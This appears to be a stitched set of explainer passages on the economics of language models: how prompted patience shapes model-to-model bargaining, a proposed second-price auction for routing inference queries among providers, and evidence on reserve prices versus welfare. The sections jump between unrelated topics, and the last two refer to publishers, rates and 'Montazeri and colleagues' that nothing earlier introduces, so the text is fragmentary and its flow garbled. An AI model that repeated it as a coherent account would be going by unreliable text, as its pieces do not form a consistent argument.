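When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's share of the surplus averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. But the level of patience the prompt assigned to each side accounted for 90% of the explained variation. A firm that delegates its bargaining to a model can change that setting at no cost.

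### An auction for model inference

Companies that run language models for others usually charge a fixed price per token (a short piece of text). Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*, propose having them bid for each query instead. In their example, two companies offer equally good answers. The first charges $0.06 per token and has a cost of $0.01, while the second charges $0.07 and has a cost of $0.04. The user pays $0.06 today, but under Vickrey's rule would pay the second company's cost, $0.04.

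The platform does not know in advance how good each company's answers are, and the companies do not know exactly what a given kind of query costs them. The platform scores every answer to estimate each company's quality, and its estimates are generous for companies it has rarely tried. It picks the lowest bid among the companies that might meet the user's quality standard, after discounting the bids of those it has tried least. It pays the winner the highest amount the winner could have bid and still won, up to a fixed maximum. Occasionally, it sends a query to a company chosen at random and pays that company the maximum.

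Rontogiannis and colleagues prove that it is an equilibrium for each company to bid its current estimate of the cost, and that with high probability nearly all queries go to the cheapest qualified company. But learning takes many queries. By their formula, with five companies and 95% confidence, the margin of error for a company's quality is about 0.10 after 1,000 queries and 0.035 after 10,000, on a scale from 0 to 1. The design therefore suits large, repetitive workloads that a program can grade, such as code with automatic tests.

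The user can pay more under the auction than under fixed prices. If the second company's cost were $0.065 instead of $0.04, the auction would charge $0.065, while the fixed price is $0.06. Experiments with Llama and Qwen models on mathematics and question-answering tests show both savings and higher payments. Users may pay less than under fixed prices when costs are close, and more when one company is much cheaper than the rest. This is a planner's auction with no reserve except the maximum payment, and nobody has yet run it with real companies bidding.

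### Profit and welfare side by side

The prediction that reserves raise revenue has the strongest evidence, with support from two field experiments. Evidence from one market supports the prediction that bidders pad less when they face more competition. The claim that publishers pay far below the value of the work is still only inferred from the elasticity, and none of these studies tested a menu of rates and fees like that of Montazeri and colleagues on real agents.

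No field test appears to have run a profit-maximising scheme and a welfare-maximising scheme on the same agents and measured both profit and welfare. The display advertising experiment comes closest, because a welfare-maximising planner would set a reserve price of zero if the space had no other use. But the experiment varied reserve prices to reveal how advertisers respond, and its main result is about revenue.

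Such a test would need the agents' costs, which they hide. A second-price auction could reveal them. An honest bid does not depend on the reserve, so an experimenter could collect one set of bids and calculate profit and welfare with and without a reserve. That would work only if the bidders were honest, and the experiments with people and with weaker language models show that many are not, even when honesty is their best strategy.
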